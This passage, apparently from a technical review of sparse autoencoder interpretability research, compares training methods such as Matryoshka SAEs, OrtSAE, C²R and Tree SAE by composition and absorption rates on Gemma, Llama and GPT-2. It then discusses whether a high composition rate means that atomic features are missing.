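| Composition rate | All decoder directions | Directions that many latents share | Misses composites whose parts occur in no other latent; counts copied and split latents |
| Nearest-neighbour similarity | Decoder directions, two at a time | Latents with one close neighbour | Misses composites of many parts; counts near duplicates |
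| Clustering coefficient | Graph of the most similar latents | Groups of mutually similar latents | Misses a composite that links two separate features; counts split latents |
| Average phi coefficient (absolute value) | Tokens on which latents fire | Latents that coincide more or less often than chance | Misses composites that replace their parts; counts atomic features that are correlated |
| Automated interpretability | Passages on which a latent fires | Firing that a short description can predict | Misses composites with a clear description |

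## Training methods that lower the composition rate

Five training methods are meant to make latents less composite. Researchers have published composition rates for two of them, Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE. The papers that introduced the other three report how often latents fire together or how similar their decoder directions are.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ latents. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

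$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big(b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

BatchTopK fixes L0, so the loss needs no separate sparsity penalty.

Suppose that "red" and "square" have latents in the smallest dictionary, and a latent for "red square" appears only in the largest. In an ordinary SAE, the composite latent can replace the two general ones whenever a red square occurs, which saves one active latent and adds no error. In a Matryoshka SAE, the four smaller dictionaries don't contain the composite, so if "red" and "square" are off, each of the four has a squared error of 2, the full squared length of the input. The two general latents therefore have to stay on, and the composite then doesn't reduce the error any further. The same reasoning applies to absorption, since a latent for "short" can't replace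 "starts with S" without increasing the error of the smaller reconstructions.

This protection covers only features that have latents in a smaller dictionary than the composite's. More than half of the latents (34,816 of 65,536) belong to the largest dictionary alone. If two rare features are both missing from the smaller dictionaries, the incentive to merge them is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

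Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where each feature could occur only with its parent. A parent's latent stopped firing in an ordinary SAE when a child was present, but it kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions matched the true features with only small overlaps. This is good evidence that the method reduces absorption, but the experiment didn't test composition, because the data had no independent attributes like colour and shape to merge.

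On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. This rate measures how often a latent for a first letter fails to fire because a latent for a specific token fires instead. The Matryoshka SAE also needed an average of one latent per letter, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance in Gemma's activations, 70% compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

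The results were less encouraging for models trained only on board games, where researchers can list in advance the board properties an SAE should find. Matryoshka SAEs recovered about as many of these properties as other designs, and somewhat fewer at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the chess model is small, with activation vectors of only 512 entries, although this is one of the few tests in which the right answers are known.

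They also varied the loss. When they gave the smaller dictionaries less weight, the reconstructions disturbed the language model's predictions no more than BatchTopK's did, but absorption got worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but gave clearly worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents. The lower absorption and the worse reconstructions seem to come from the same pressure on early latents, so it is hard to get the first without the second.

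Bussmann and colleagues estimate that a Matryoshka SAE takes about 50% longer to train. Korznikov and colleagues repeat that figure, but in their own timings a Matryoshka SAE took 373 minutes, 15% longer than the 325 minutes for a BatchTopK SAE.

### Feature hedging

Korznikov and colleagues object that the small dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE can themselves merge features. They take this point from a 2025 paper by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, which uses the term *feature hedging* for when an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features.

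A narrow dictionary can lower its average error by mixing part of one feature into another feature's latent. Suppose feature $i$ is present 30% of the time that feature $j$ is, and never occurs without it. Both have strength 1, and their directions are at right angles. The dictionary has a latent for $j$ but none for $i$. If the latent's direction is exactly $v_j$, the average squared error when $j$ occurs is 0.30, because $i$ is sometimes present and never reconstructed. If the direction is $v_j + 0.3\,v_i$, the latent is slightly wrong every time, but the average error falls to 0.21. This kind of partial merger reduces the error at any positive correlation, whereas the whole-feature mergers that Mencattini and colleagues analysed do so only when $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time.

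In a Matryoshka SAE, the wider dictionaries also use the same latent, and $i$ may have its own latent there. If it does, the added component along $v_i$ is harmful, because it introduces an error whenever $j$ occurs alone, and no latent can subtract that error. The best component across all the dictionaries is about 0.08 if only the smallest of five lacks a latent for $i$, and about 0.26 if four of the five lack one, which is nearly as much as in a narrow SAE trained alone. Hedging should therefore mostly involve a common feature and a correlated one too rare to get an early latent.

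Hedging would barely affect the composition rate, because even a component of 0.26 accounts for only about 6% of the direction's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues say that hedging makes latents less interpretable, but their Matryoshka latents scored similarly to BatchTopK and OrtSAE latents on interpretability. They did not measure hedging directly, so their results leave its size in language models uncertain.

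Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, also argue that Matryoshka latents can remain redundant or composite. They trained a Matryoshka SAE repeatedly, each time keeping the encoder directions of the latents that contributed most to Gemma's next-token predictions and reinitializing everything else. After seven rounds, the 197 latents kept in both of the last two selections became the core of new SAEs. These had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. Latents that are kept through retraining are more reproducible, but a composite latent could also be kept if it contributes enough to prediction.

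### OrtSAE

OrtSAE leaves the dictionary unordered and instead penalises decoder directions for being similar. At each training step, Korznikov and colleagues divide the latents at random into $K$ equal chunks $C_1, \dots, C_K$ and compute

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \ne i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2.$$

The training loss is the ordinary BatchTopK loss plus this penalty, weighted by $\gamma = 0.25$. The penalty compares each latent with its nearest neighbour in the same chunk. Because the similarity is squared, the penalty acts more strongly on latents with close neighbours. Its gradient with respect to the similarity is seven times as large at 0.7 as at 0.1.

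The chunks make the calculation practical. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, and splitting it into eight chunks of 8,192 reduces the number of comparisons at each step to about 270 million. Any two latents still share a chunk about once every eight steps, or roughly 30,000 times during training, so similar latents rarely go long without being penalized.

In a dictionary with latents for "red", "square" and "red square", each latent has a neighbour at a similarity of 0.71 and contributes 0.5 to the sum whenever that neighbour is in its chunk. If the dictionary instead has a latent for every combination of colour and shape, each contributes at most 0.25, and orthogonal atomic latents contribute nothing. The penalty doesn't depend on how often a latent fires, but the saving from a composite grows with how often its parts occur together. OrtSAE should therefore be best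 at removing rare composites, since a common one may save enough to outweigh the penalty.

OrtSAE's composition rate was about 31% lower than BatchTopK's on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and 15% lower on layer 12 of Gemma, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The abstract's claim that OrtSAE "discovers 9% more distinct features" is based on the 9% of OrtSAE latents that had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a similarity of 0.2 or more. In the other direction, 1.5% of BatchTopK latents had no such counterpart. Random directions would have similarities not far below 0.2, so some of the distinct OrtSAE latents may not represent anything. Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE on the same layer and found that 4.61% of its latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. If the original OrtSAE had a similar share, and dead latents kept nearly random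 directions, they could make up half of the distinct features.

Dead latents would also lower the composition rate. At 4.6% of the dictionary, they could reduce a rate of 0.40 by about 0.02. That would be a third of the 0.06 reduction on layer 12, but only a small part of the reduction on layer 20.

OrtSAE loses little reconstruction accuracy. On layer 20, it explained 83.6% of the variance in Gemma's activations and 76.2% in Llama's, in each case 0.7 percentage points less than BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs explained 3.2 and 4.7 points less than BatchTopK. The three methods had nearly the same effect on Gemma's predictions, at least on layer 12. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with reconstructions at an L0 of 70, its prediction loss rose from 2.4533 to 2.5312 with BatchTopK, 2.5319 with OrtSAE and 2.5321 with Matryoshka.

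The penalty adds little training time only in a modified version that computes it at every fifth step and multiplies its weight by five. With eight chunks, this version took 361 minutes, 36 minutes (11%) longer than BatchTopK. Computing the penalty at every step would therefore probably add about three hours, or 55%. With 64 chunks, the modified version took only 4% longer than BatchTopK, but smaller chunks weaken the penalty. Nearest-neighbour similarity rose from about 0.10 with four chunks to 0.20 with 64, and absorption and the composition rate rose slightly.

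### OrtSAE on practical tasks

Korznikov and colleagues also evaluated both designs on SAEBench, a public collection of tests for SAEs. One test, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted shortcut, such as using gender to guess a person's profession. The researchers switch off the latents most closely related to the shortcut and measure how much the classifier's accuracy recovers. An SAE should do well if its latent for gender is separate from its latents for professions.

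| SAE design | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Llama 3 8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.308 | 0.103 |
| OrtSAE | 0.322 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka | 0.385 | 0.191 |

OrtSAE scores higher than BatchTopK in both models, though only slightly in Gemma, and lower than Matryoshka in both. The 6% in the abstract comes from layer 12, where Matryoshka also scored highest. The three methods ranked in the same order in a related test that switches off the latents for one class and checks whether a classifier still recognises the other classes. In a test of how well a few latents can predict a concept such as sentiment, OrtSAE did about as well as the other two.

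RAVEL, another test in the collection, is closer to the experiment that moved Tokyo towards Paris. It measures whether editing latents can change one attribute of a city or other entity, such as its country, without changing the others. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE had equivalent scores. If Matryoshka and OrtSAE had split bundles such as Tokyo's country, language and currency into separate latents, they should have scored higher than BatchTopK. Their lower composition rates may come from other kinds of shared structure, or the separated latents may not match the attributes that RAVEL tests.

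### Joint training with a meta-SAE

Levinson makes decomposability itself part of the loss. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE and tries to reconstruct its decoder directions, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs well. If $\hat d_i$ is the reconstruction of direction $d_i$, the penalty for latent $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

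and the main SAE minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}(x) + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

The value of $p_i$ is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and falls as the error grows. Training alternates between the two SAEs. The main SAE trains for ten steps with the meta-SAE frozen, which moves each decoder direction away from its current reconstruction. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps to reconstruct the new directions.

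An advantage of this penalty over OrtSAE is that it can detect a latent with many parts even if the latent is not very similar to any single neighbour. However, it pushes only weakly on the latents that decompose most cleanly. The push on a direction is proportional to $e \cdot \exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$, where $e$ is the size of the reconstruction error, so it is zero when the reconstruction is perfect. With Levinson's preferred $\sigma^2 = 1$, the push is strongest when the squared error is 0.5, and less than a quarter as strong for a latent that the meta-SAE reproduces to within a squared error of 0.01.

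Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, using nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$. The table shows the change in the average size of the phi coefficient, which measures how far latents fire together more or less often than chance, and in the reconstruction error:

| $\lambda_2$ | Phi, $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | Phi, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Phi, $\sigma^2 = 3$ | Error, $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | Error, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Error, $\sigma^2 = 3$ |
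|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −3.5% | +2.0% | +3.5% | +1.8% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | −7.5% | −4.4% | +5.5% | +9.3% | +5.7% |
| 1.0 | +3.8% | +2.8% | +2.6% | +13.1% | +19.6% | +13.5% |

The best setting lowered phi by 7.5% and raised the average interpretability score by 7.6%. However, the SAE's reconstructions increased the language model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE.

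Levinson writes that the effect grows steadily with $\lambda_2$, but the table contradicts this, since all three settings with the strongest penalty raised phi. Levinson attributes these poor results to too strong a penalty, which forces directions apart even when they share structure for a good reason.

The baseline is a larger problem. These percentages compare against one ordinary SAE, and Levinson's four others had a lower average phi. Compared with that average, phi is only about 2% lower at the best setting and is higher at the other eight. Some of that 2% may also be luck, because Levinson chose the best setting by its phi score. The rise in interpretability doesn't depend on this baseline but is weak evidence about composition.

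On Gemma 2 9B, changes in phi were small and went in both directions, and only one of the six settings clearly improved interpretability, by 8.6%. That setting had also done best on GPT-2 large, which is mildly encouraging.

Levinson reports no composition rate, although the penalty depends on the same reconstruction errors as the rate. Training a fresh meta-SAE on the finished dictionary would test whether the penalty lowers the rate. The meta-SAE should be fresh because the main SAE may only have learned directions that the one it trained against reconstructs poorly. The published examples, such as "too" and "cookies", don't show whether the rate fell, because they mostly show sense blending rather than composition.

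### C²R

Jin and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE judges each token in isolation, so nothing encourages it to use the same latent for a feature every time. Their method, C²R (for Cross-sample Consistency Regularization), looks at how a latent behaves across a whole batch. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on all tokens in the batch, let $j(i)$ be its nearest neighbour, and let $\rho_i$ be their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The added loss is

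$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C}^2\text{R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\,\big(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_{j(i)}\|_2\big).$$

Penalizing the lengths $\|z_i\|_2$ favours using one latent consistently for each feature. Suppose a feature occurs on 100 tokens with strength 1. If a single latent represents it, that latent has a length of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents with nearly the same direction each activate on 50 of the tokens, their lengths add up to about 14.1. An L1 penalty is 100 in both cases, so it favours neither arrangement.

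The factor $\rho_i^2$ limits the penalty to latents that resemble each other. The penalty is zero for a dictionary with perpendicular latents for each colour and shape, but if the dictionary has a latent for every combination, $\rho_i^2 = 0.25$ for every latent. Like OrtSAE's penalty, it pushes similar directions apart, but it pushes harder on latents that fire often or strongly. This should make it better at breaking up common composites, and it constrains rare latents less as they develop. In the comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.90% of C²R's latents were dead, compared with 4.61% of OrtSAE's.

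Jin and colleagues support the method with a proof about two latents, one of which takes over a share $\alpha$ of the other's feature. The proof covers splitting and absorption, but not the merging of independent features. It shows that the sum of the two latents' lengths grows with $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ passes a threshold, which is about 0.1 for a typical pair. In their SAEs, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs were above the threshold. Below it, the lengths alone would favour slightly more absorption, so the method relies on the similarity factor to discourage small overlaps.

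Their "composition" score is nearest-neighbour similarity. These are averages over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 100:

| SAE design | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 |

C²R produces lower similarity than OrtSAE by a tiny margin that is consistent across runs. Its advantage in absorption is within the margin of error. Because both methods penalise similarity directly, a meta-SAE would test more independently whether they have separated composite features.

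Raising C²R's penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered similarity from 0.294 to 0.099 without worsening the reconstructions' effect on Gemma's predictions. At a weight of 10, similarity fell to 0.078, but the predictions began to get worse. Like the version of OrtSAE that uses less compute, C²R uses chunks of 8,192 latents and computes its penalty every fifth step. It takes slightly longer to train. C²R can also be added to other designs, and adding it to OrtSAE lowered similarity from 0.105 to 0.066.

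### Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues combine Matryoshka's nested reconstructions with an explicit tree. Tree SAE arranges its latents in two or four layers and gives each latent at most one parent from an earlier layer. A latent can fire only if its parent fires:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}(i)}(x) > 0 \text{ or } i \text{ has no parent},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

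The latents in each layer must reconstruct the input together with those in all earlier layers, so parent latents have to be useful on their own.

This removes much of the reward for absorption. A latent for commas can't reduce the number of active latents by replacing its parent latent for punctuation, because it can fire only when the parent does. Since the parent already supplies the "punctuation" direction, the child needs to add only what is specific to commas.

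The rule suits hierarchies better than independent attributes. If "square" were a child of "red", it could fire only on red squares, and the SAE would need another "square" latent, with nearly the same direction, under "blue". The SAE can avoid this duplication by leaving colours and shapes without parents, but then the tree does not prevent other latents from combining a colour with a shape.

Forcing two latents to fire together also doesn't make them related. In one Tree SAE, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual test requires only that the parent be active whenever the child is, so it counted the time latent as the parent of a latent for political parties. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter test, which also requires the directions of both latents to align with the child's concept. Tree SAEs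 had many more pairs that passed this test than other designs did, though some pairs in their trees still failed.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had slightly worse nearest-neighbour similarity than Matryoshka SAEs. Both scored much better than TopK SAEs, in which every input activates the same number of latents. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka SAEs. They also reconstructed activations more accurately than the other two designs.

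The main drawback is dead latents. A latent whose parent rarely fires has little chance to learn, so the training procedure periodically takes latents that have not fired for more than 10 million tokens and moves them to parents that still leave large errors. Many latents still remain dead, and Cao and colleagues think a less rigid rule may be necessary.

### Gains and costs

The methods' results are hard to rank because they come from different models and measures.

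| Method | Model and layer | Measure | Change | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Composition rate | −29% | Explained variance falls from 0.843 to 0.811 |
| OrtSAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Composition rate | −31% | Explained variance falls from 0.843 to 0.836 |
| Joint meta-SAE | GPT-2 large, layer 20 | Average phi | −7.5%, or about −2% against the other baselines | Squared error rises by 9.3% |
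| C²R | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Nearest-neighbour similarity | −70% | No measurable loss in Gemma's predictions |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Large fall, slightly less than Matryoshka's | More accurate than TopK |

Matryoshka and OrtSAE are the fairest methods to compare because Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the same data. The two methods' composition rates on layer 20 differ by less than 0.01. OrtSAE has better reconstructions, but Matryoshka has far less absorption (0.015 against 0.095 in Gemma) and is better at removing spurious correlations. Dictionaries with nearly the same composition rate can evidently differ a good deal in usefulness.

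The runs by Jin and colleagues show the same pattern with nearest-neighbour similarity. Matryoshka had a higher similarity than OrtSAE and C²R, so it was the most composite of the three by that measure, but it had the least absorption. It also scored best at removing spurious correlations, with 0.117, compared with 0.105 for C²R, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for BatchTopK.

This is probably because these tasks depend on when latents fire. To remove gender from a classifier, a researcher needs a latent that fires whenever gender is present. Matryoshka training directly rewards general latents for staying on, while penalties on decoder directions do so only indirectly. Matryoshka therefore looks like the better choice for finding or removing a broad concept, despite its less accurate reconstructions. OrtSAE and C²R make more sense when accurate reconstruction matters most.

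## Whether a high rate means that atomic features are lost

Researchers try to lower the composition rate because they read a high rate as a sign that composites have displaced atomic features. That conclusion depends on three claims:

1. The decoder directions are largely sums of a few shared parts.
2. The shared parts are features that the language model uses.
3. These features have no reliable latents of their own in the dictionary.

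The composition rate tests only the first claim, and it implies little about missing latents. The earlier dictionary of 64 latents, one for each pairing of eight colours with eight shapes, has a rate of 1 and no latent for any single colour or shape, such as "red" or "square". Adding a latent for each colour and each shape brings the dictionary to 80 latents. A quarter-size meta-SAE then has 20 meta-latents, still enough for the 16 parts, so the rate is again 1 even though the dictionary now has a latent for every atomic feature.

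### How to check for a missing latent

To show that a dictionary has lost "red", a researcher needs labelled text. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations can confirm that the model represents the colour. The researcher then looks for the single latent whose firing best matches the labels. If no latent comes close, the dictionary has no latent for "red". If one does, the researcher still has to measure its *recall*, the share of red things on which it fires. Recall should be measured separately for red squares and red circles, because a "red" latent may work everywhere except where a composite latent fires instead.

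Absorption tests apply this method to first letters. In the version that Cao and colleagues describe, a latent represents a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of a latent's firings that are correct. If adding another latent raises the score by more than 0.03, the letter counts as split. The absorption rate is calculated from the cases that the chosen latents miss.

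*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports both composite directions and recall for one example. Its SAEs were trained on the output of Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into one vector. The table gives recall for the property "begins with *a*" separately for three two-letter beginnings. The coefficients refer to latents in a dictionary of 131,072.

| Dictionary size | Main parts of the latent's direction | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
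|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.91 "a" | 0.962 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
| 2,048 | 0.92 "a" | 0.236 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 2,048 | 0.85 "ab", 0.36 "a" | 0.873 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 2,048 | 0.84 "ap", 0.34 "a" | 0.003 | 0.887 | 0.000 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 "as", 0.36 "a" | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.783 |

The larger dictionary still has a latent for "a", with almost the same direction as before, but that latent no longer fires on most of these cases. Three composite latents fire on them instead. The "a" part makes up only about an eighth of each composite direction's squared length, if the parts are roughly perpendicular. A modest overlap between directions can therefore accompany a large loss of recall.

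A better statistic of the decoder cannot replace the recall test either. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their firing can vary independently, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, two latents with the same direction can never fire together if each fires on a different half of a feature's occurrences, while two latents that always fire together can have perpendicular directions.

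The recall test works only for features that somebody has thought of and labelled. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has far too many candidates to label, so a single number that can be computed without labels is attractive.

### The case for the inference

The best argument that a high rate means atomic features are lost comes from why composites form. A composite reduces the number of active latents only if the latents for its parts switch off. So if the pressure for sparsity produced the shared parts in a decoder, the latents for those parts should tend to be inactive wherever a composite is active, and this same inactivity lowers their recall.

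The GPT-2 experiments support each of the other claims to some extent. Many meta-latents have a close match in a small dictionary but none in the large one they come from, so the large one seems to lack latents for them. The Tokyo edits suggest that GPT-2 uses at least some of the parts separately. Korznikov and colleagues also report that their two designs with the lowest composition rates have much less absorption than the other two. They take a high rate to show that the meta-SAE has rebuilt the latents from "shared, atomic sub-features".

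This makes composition a reasonable first guess when a rate is well above the copying baseline. But the argument from sparsity assumes that the shared parts came from merging. Feature splitting and relationships between concepts also produce shared parts, without necessarily stopping a general latent from firing.

### Would an ideal dictionary have a low rate?

A reader of *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* objected in the comments that a smaller, slightly lossy meta-SAE might compress even an ideal dictionary, as long as ignoring rare events or properties added little error. One of the researchers replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its latents, so a meta-SAE would find nothing, but wasn't sure that such an SAE is possible or desirable.

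The objection holds for rates near the copying baseline of about 0.25, which a meta-SAE can reach without finding any structure. It is less convincing for higher rates. A meta-SAE gives every latent equal weight, so it gains little by ignoring rare ones. Reaching BatchTopK's 0.490 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B almost certainly requires directions that share some structure.

The reply assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model's true features are unrelated. French and German are both European languages, so a model might well give them similar directions. If so, even the features in a perfect dictionary would share parts.

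Whether the shared part makes "French" a composite feature depends on how the model uses it. If the model also uses "European language" as a feature, then "French" is not atomic by the usual definition, and a meta-SAE correctly divides it. If the model never uses the shared part on its own, the overlap is only geometric. Telling these cases apart requires changing the shared part and observing the model's output. Measuring the composition rate doesn't include this test.

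The composition rate can also depend on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, point out that one can multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and undo the change at the start of the next computation. This changes the angles between directions but leaves the network's output the same. An exact sum remains exact, since $A(c+s) = Ac + As$, so the coloured shapes would still have a rate of 1. But the size of a reconstruction error changes, so a rate of 0.34 or 0.49 can change too. Comparing SAEs trained on the same layer holds the coordinates constant, but other coordinates could still change which SAE scores lower.

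### Einstein as a unit

The researchers who split GPT-2's Einstein latent into science, Germany and other parts accept that Einstein may still be the right unit for some purposes. They contrast two philosophical accounts of concepts. On the containment account, a complex concept is made up of simpler ones. On the inferential account, it is a separate concept that makes a thinker inclined to infer the simpler ones. If the inferential account fits language models better, the German part of the Einstein direction is something the model infers about Einstein, and removing it would not leave a more basic concept of Einstein.

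An Einstein latent can be a proper unit and still cause a loss. Someone who searches a text for Germans with the dictionary's German latent will miss Einstein if that latent is silent on his name. The reverse is also possible, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that royalty and the token "Queen" have perpendicular directions $r$ and $q$ of length 1, and that both have strength 1 on the word "Queen". The activation vector can be written in two ways:

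$$r + q \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \left(q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\right).$$

The royalty latent has an activation of 1 on the left, where the "Queen" latent adds only $q$, and one half on the right, where the "Queen" latent supplies the rest of the royalty direction. Each version is exact and uses two latents. The "Queen" direction is composite only on the right, but the royalty latent fires on "Queen" in both versions, so its recall is perfect. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses a similar rearrangement to show that when one feature always accompanies another, their directions are not unique even though their firing patterns are. A sparsity penalty favours reducing the royalty latent's activation all the way to zero, so the intermediate version on the right may be uncommon in ordinary SAEs. It is more likely in designs that favour keeping general latents active.

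There is also some evidence that whole latents behave like units. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested whether the effects of latents on a model's behaviour add up. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active latents, removed random subsets of them, and measured a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They fitted a simple model in which each latent has a fixed effect to 256 of these subsets, and tested its predictions on another 128.

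For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the additive model left about 2% of the variation unexplained. When the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with random rotations that span the same space and have the same total, the unexplained share rose to 12%. The SAE's latents did better than the rotations in all 18 combinations of three language models and six behaviours. Interactions between latents were small but real, since adding a term for each pair raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions mattered much more when the researchers steered a model with combined latents on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The additive model reached only 0.587 on this test, and the pair terms raised it to 0.779.

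These results support treating the Einstein latent as a feature in its own right, because latents seem to be better units of behaviour than arbitrary mixtures of latents. But additivity is a poor test of whether a unit is atomic. If "red" and "square" affect each other inside the model, separate latents for them will show an interaction, whereas a single "red square" latent includes the joint effect, so merging them could improve the score. A more useful test would remove random subsets of a single latent's meta-latents. If the German part of the Einstein latent had its own consistent effect on the output whether or not the science part was present, that would be good evidence that the model uses the parts.

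### Are the parts simpler than the whole?

The paper that introduced meta-SAEs describes it as plausible that meta-latents are more atomic than the latents they came from, but adds that it would not be surprising if they were only about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. A meta-latent may itself be a composite, because a meta-SAE learns common combinations of decoder directions just as an SAE learns common combinations of features.

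The parts that make up a latent may themselves be composites. The original latent would still not be atomic, but this would weaken the claim that atomic features are missing, because the parts that seem to be missing may not be atomic features.

Evidence from other dictionaries makes the problem worse. Leask and colleagues treated latents in a large SAE as combinations of latents in a smaller one, whereas *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* decomposes latents in a small dictionary into latents from a larger one. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films and toys. Its direction is a combination of several latents from the dictionary of 131,072, including separate ones for the electrical device and the franchise.

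Both decompositions can be accurate. When a dictionary has many more directions than dimensions, a sparse sum is an equation between directions and doesn't determine which side is more basic. In the "transform" case, the texts on which the latents fire show which side is more basic, because the three senses are plainly different. The texts don't show this for Einstein, since science and Germany are broader than Einstein but not obviously simpler in the model.

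### Low similarity and unique codes

An orthogonality penalty like OrtSAE's would lower the composition rate even if it recovered no features, since random directions have a rate of only about 0.27.

OrtSAE's decoder is clearly better than random, since its reconstructions are almost as good as BatchTopK's. OrtSAE also has less than half as much absorption as BatchTopK on layer 20 of Gemma. Absorption depends on when latents fire, which the penalty doesn't measure, so at least part of the improvement is in how the latents behave.

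Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, offer a theoretical reason to want dissimilar directions. Let $\mu$ be the largest similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in a dictionary. A known theorem guarantees that a sum of at most $K$ directions has only one such decomposition if

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

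When this holds, two different sets of active latents can't produce the same reconstruction, which removes one source of ambiguity.

The condition is too strict for the SAEs whose composition rates are known. With 70 active latents, $\mu$ would have to be below 0.0072. But the Welch bound, a standard result, implies that some pair among 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions must have a similarity of at least 0.020, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition. Miller and colleagues used 20 active latents, for which $\mu$ must be below 0.026. A dictionary could in principle meet this limit, but only if its directions were spread almost perfectly evenly.

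A unique code can also consist entirely of composites. The 64 coloured shapes have a largest similarity of 0.5, so the theorem covers codes with one active latent. This dictionary needs only one active latent per code, so its codes are unique even though none of its latents is atomic.

Miller and colleagues further trained an SAE for Gemma 2 2B on mathematical problems, with penalties of different strengths. They then fixed its decoder, inserted the SAE into the model and adjusted the model's other weights to work with it. Stronger penalties did not significantly change accuracy on grade-school mathematics or the interpretability of latents, and the descriptions of different latents became less alike. The researchers also swapped latents for male first names in 3,960 test cases, and report that these swaps worked better with a stronger penalty. These results suggest that a model can work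 well with nearly perpendicular latents. They are much weaker evidence that the original model had such features, because the researchers adjusted the model to fit the SAE.

### Composition and absorption in the same dictionaries

The absorption rate measures missing recall directly for one family of features, so it can test what the composition rate implies. Korznikov and colleagues measured both on the same SAEs, at layer 20 of two models:

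| SAE design | Composition rate, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption rate, Gemma 2 2B | Composition rate, Llama 3 8B | Absorption rate, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| BatchTopK | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The two newer designs score lower than the two older ones on both measures in both models. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the composition rate is a fair substitute for a recall test.

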